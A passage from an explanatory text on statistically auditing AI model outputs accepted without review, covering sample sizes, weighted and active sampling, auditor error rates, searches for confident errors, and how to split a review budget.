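| 280 | 21 | ±2.8 points |
| 480 | 37 | ±2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 76 | ±1.0 point |

The margin formula is unreliable when the sample contains few or no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the "rule of three". After 300 checks without an error, an organisation can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

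Finding no errors in a small sample therefore doesn't show that errors are rare. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that keeps a statistical summary of published studies up to date. One agent audited the figures that another had extracted from 30 randomly chosen papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By the rule of three, as many as 10% of the papers could still contain such an error. The auditing agent may also have missed errors in the 30 papers it checked.

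Measuring very rare errors requires very large samples. In the Norwegian screening records, about one in 1,000 of the examinations that the AI would have cleared involved cancer. An audit of 300 such examinations would find no cancer about three times in four. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checks, all of which found no cancer.

### The same problem in legal review

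Lawyers use this kind of audit when software helps them search for evidence. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. The software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and the lawyers read those near the top and set the rest aside. They then read a random sample of the documents they set aside. The share of relevant documents in that sample is called the elusion rate.

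Suppose lawyers read 100,000 documents from a collection of a million and find 40,000 relevant ones. They then sample 1,500 of the 900,000 discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. At that rate, about 9,000 of the discarded documents are relevant, so the search found 40,000 of about 49,000 relevant documents, or 82%. Because the sample contained only 15 relevant documents, the true share could be anywhere from about 73% to 89%.

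Confidence-based review needs the same conversion, because a low error rate among accepted outputs doesn't show what share of the model's errors reach a reviewer.

### Checking some outputs more often than others

An organisation may want to check accepted outputs more often when the model's confidence was lower, since those are more likely to be wrong. It can still estimate the overall error rate if it records each output's chance of being selected and weights each error by the inverse of that chance.

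Suppose 200 of the 800 accepted invoices have scores just above the threshold and the other 600 have higher scores. A clerk checks 100 from each group at random and finds 14 errors in the first and two in the second. Each invoice in the first group had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so each error there counts as two. Each invoice in the second had a 1 in 6 chance, so each error there counts as six. The estimate is 14 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 40 errors, or 5% of the 800. Without weighting, 16 errors in 200 checks would have given an estimate of 8%.

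Dividing the checks this way also makes the estimate slightly more precise, with a margin of about 2.2 points, compared with 2.6 for 200 checks spread evenly over all 800 invoices. The most efficient division, Neyman allocation, makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's error rate. Here that means about 90 checks in the first group and 110 in the second.

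The error rates aren't known at the start, so a small pilot audit can guide where reviewers check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) used one on labels that a Qwen model had given to LinkedIn records. In a pilot of 350 records, people found 62 that the model had wrongly left unflagged and eight that it had wrongly flagged, so the next round of checks went to unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule about location, the pilot had 28 wrongly unflagged records and 12 wrongly flagged ones, and the next round covered both groups.

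Weighting works only if every output has a known chance of selection above zero. If a clerk checks whatever looks odd to her, nobody knows how likely she was to pick any given invoice. The errors she finds are worth correcting, but they can't be used in the estimate.

### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, turn this idea into a general method. It begins with the model's prediction for every item and uses the checks to correct the total:

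estimate = average over all items of [prediction + (truth − prediction) / chance of selection]

The second term applies only to the items that people check. In an audit, the true value is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the prediction can be the probability of error implied by the confidence score.

Suppose the 200 less confident invoices all have scores of 0.92 and the other 600 have scores of 0.98. The scores imply 16 + 12 = 28 errors. The clerk checks 100 invoices in the first group and finds 14 errors, where the scores implied eight. Because she checked half the group, each of the six extra errors counts as two, which adds 12 to the estimate. In the second group she finds two errors, as the scores implied, so the estimate for that group stays the same. The corrected estimate is 28 + 12 = 40 errors.

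Poor scores make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average. The estimate is most precise when each item's chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. That size is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.40 for an output with a 20% chance of being wrong, and about 0.10 for one with a 1% chance. An auditor should therefore check the first output four times as often as the second, although it is 20 times as likely to be wrong.

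Zrnic and Candès tested the method on surveys and scientific data. To estimate how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's messages after the 2020 election, it needed about 25% fewer answers than a method that used the same predictions but chose people at random, and over 85% fewer than a method with no model. In an analysis of age and income, it saved more than 60% compared with random choice. The savings would probably be smaller for rare errors among accepted outputs, because even good scores would give most of those errors a low estimated chance of being wrong.

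Overconfident scores can make the method worse than simple random sampling. If an output with a 1 in 500 chance of selection is selected and turns out to be wrong, it counts as about 500 errors. In a batch of 1,638, that would add 30 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Most audits would miss that output and underestimate the error rate, while an occasional audit would include it and greatly overestimate the rate.

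Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in some uniform sampling. If half of 200 checks are spread evenly over 1,638 outputs, every output has at least a 6% chance of selection, so each error found counts as at most about 16 in the estimate. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, set the mixture by first labeling some items to see how well the scores predict the model's mistakes. If the scores predict them poorly, they move the selection chances closer to equal. They tested this on labels and stated confidence from OpenAI's GPT-4o for the political leaning of articles, the politeness of requests and misinformation in headlines. Sampling by stated confidence alone often gave very wide intervals. The mixture was essentially never worse than either uniform or confidence-based sampling, though the guarantee behind it holds only for large samples.

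*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to statistics that combine items in pairs or larger groups. AUROC compares outputs in pairs, so such work could eventually reduce the reviewing needed to measure how well confidence scores rank errors.

### When the auditors make mistakes

All these calculations assume that auditors recognise every error. Suppose they catch a share *s* of the wrong outputs and wrongly flag a share *f* of the right ones. The share of outputs they flag is then *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and solving for the true error rate gives

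*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose auditors catch 60% of errors, wrongly flag 1% of correct outputs, and flag 26 of 480 outputs (5.4%). The corrected error rate is then (0.054 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 7.5%. The correction also multiplies the margin of error by 1/0.59, or about 1.7, and any uncertainty about the 60% and 1% figures widens it further.

False flags do more damage than missed errors when errors are rare. If the same auditors wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs, about two thirds of their flags would be false. In the fact-checking experiment, single raters overturned 29% of the AI's correct verdicts in the queue. A second person should therefore check every flag before anyone counts it or changes the output. If that removes the false flags, the formula becomes *p* = *q*/*s*.

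An organisation can measure *s* by planting outputs that it knows to be wrong. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because of the prevalence effect. It can also have two people audit the same sample separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 18, including 15 of the first person's 20. This suggests that the second person catches 75% of errors and that the sample contains 18/0.75 = 24. The true total is probably higher, because two people tend to overlook the same difficult errors.

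### Searching for confident errors

An audit sample contains few errors when the error rate is low. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a firm that wants to keep adverts away from hate speech, which appears on fewer than one web page in 1,000. If a classifier catches 95% of the pages that contain hate speech, people would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one it missed.

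Researchers paid people to look for mistakes made by a classifier that flagged hateful web pages. Participants submitted web addresses and earned up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong, with larger payments when the classifier was more confident. Early versions worked badly. People waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, some submitted random pages, and many found it easier to send harmless pages the classifier had flagged than hateful ones it had missed. Faster feedback and separate tasks for the two kinds of error helped.

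In the final version, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error in the hate-speech classifier, compared with 9% of pages drawn evenly from all levels of confidence. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. The classifier had been completely confident when it made a quarter of the errors that participants found. The errors had enough in common for a new model to learn them. The idea later spread to image recognition. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 that rewarded people for finding photos that models misclassified.

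Paid searches work best when participants can find or invent inputs. An accounts department can't ask strangers to look through its invoices, but its own staff could make up difficult ones. Participants chose the pages, so the 27% is not an error rate. They can also find only the kinds of mistake they think to look for.

Guided search looks for errors among a model's existing outputs. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, trained a model on photos of black dogs and of cats that were not black, so it confidently labeled white dogs as cats. Their software grouped accepted outputs with similar features and scores, and a person checked one output from each group. The software then returned most often to the groups where checks had found errors, but still tried the others occasionally. It soon concentrated on the white and brown dogs and rarely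 selected the white cats. On a measure that rewards each error found and subtracts a penalty for checking, it beat both random checks and checks of the least confident accepted outputs.

The method depends on errors clustering, and it can keep finding the same kind of error. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, ran it on a similar set of pet photos, and most of the first five errors it found were photos of tabby cats near a cage. They proposed a search that rewards variety, and it scored 24% to 46% higher on their own measure.

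Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that both studies counted an error as confident if its score was above 0.65. A calibrated model is wrong on 35% of outputs at that score, so many of the "confident" errors were to be expected from their scores. Maurer and Bennette search instead for areas where errors are more common than the scores imply, which is where the threshold is failing.

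People and software can also search together. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) extracted simple rules that approximated a model's confident decisions, such as "a review that contains 'best' and not 'bad' is positive". They then asked people to edit an example so that it still fitted the rule but its true label changed. Their method scored 32% to 69% higher than Lakkaraju and colleagues' method on three sets of text. But the models in these guided-search studies were small classifiers, and most were trained on data with deliberate gaps, which made confident errors unusually common.

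A second model can check every accepted output and leave only the disagreements for people to review. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a second checker disputed 30 of the 1,002 items that a first had passed. The paper's author examined all 30 and judged 13 invalid and one uncertain, so nearly half of the disputes pointed to a possible error. Those 14 are 1.4% of the items, but this is not the error rate, because nobody knows how many errors both checkers missed. That number could be large, since Shi and colleagues found that two models' mistakes overlap more than a model's and a person's.

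Automatic tests flag outputs that break a known rule. On an invoice, the items should add up to the total, and the bank account should match the supplier's record. A misread total of 310.00 would fail if the items came to 810.00, however confident the model was. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) combines tests that measure how far a value extracted by software from scientific papers departs from physical laws, other reports of the same quantity and a model's prediction. The software divides each result by its flagging threshold and ranks the records by the largest of the three. Reviewers can then check a few hundred records instead of ten thousand.

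Such tests miss any error that breaks no rule. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) measured this for a set of questions models answer by writing database queries. An automatic check flagged 73 questions whose reference answers looked faulty, and people confirmed defects in 40 of them (55%). But people found defects in eight of 40 questions (20%) sampled from those the check had examined but not flagged. The estimated defect rate for the whole set ranged from 12% to 23%, and three quarters of the estimate's variance came from questions the check had never examined.

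### Splitting a fixed budget

Audit checks take reviewers' time away from the review queue. Suppose a department's document reader processes 10,000 invoices a month, and its clerks have time to check 1,000. The 500 lowest-confidence readings contain 200 errors (40%), the next 300 contain 60 (20%), the next 200 contain 20 (10%), and the other 9,000 contain 135 (1.5%). For simplicity, assume that clerks correct every error they see.

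| Least confident invoices checked | Random checks of the rest | Errors corrected | Margin after one month | Margin after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 280 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 800 | 200 | about 263 | ±1.8 points | ±0.7 points |
| 500 | 500 | about 211 | ±1.3 points | ±0.5 points |

Reviewers make only about 17 fewer corrections a month when the first 200 checks are random, because those checks replace the least productive part of the queue. Making another 300 checks random loses 52 more corrections and improves the estimate much less. In this example, a department that has never audited its accepted outputs should probably start with the 800/200 split. It could also audit more heavily for the first month or two, when it knows least, and then cut back.

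Even 200 checks a month can reveal a large change in the inputs. In the earlier hypothetical example of distribution shift, the error rate among accepted outputs rose from 2% to 8%. An audit of 200 would find about four errors in a normal month and 16 after the shift. If the company investigated whenever it found nine or more, it would have a false alarm in about one normal month in 50, and the chance of missing the shift in any one month would also be about one in 50. A rise from 2% to 3% would take much longer to notice.

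Ordinary review of unflagged cases also catches types of error that the AI can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review raised that to 25. Ordinary review still helped when the AI flagged every error it could detect, raising the number from 21 to 27.

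Once the audit shows where errors are likely, reviewers can use part of their budget for targeted searches. If three of the errors in a month's sample come from one supplier's new invoice layout, a clerk can pull every invoice with that layout and correct any errors. She must still estimate the error rate from the random checks alone, without adding the errors found in the targeted search.
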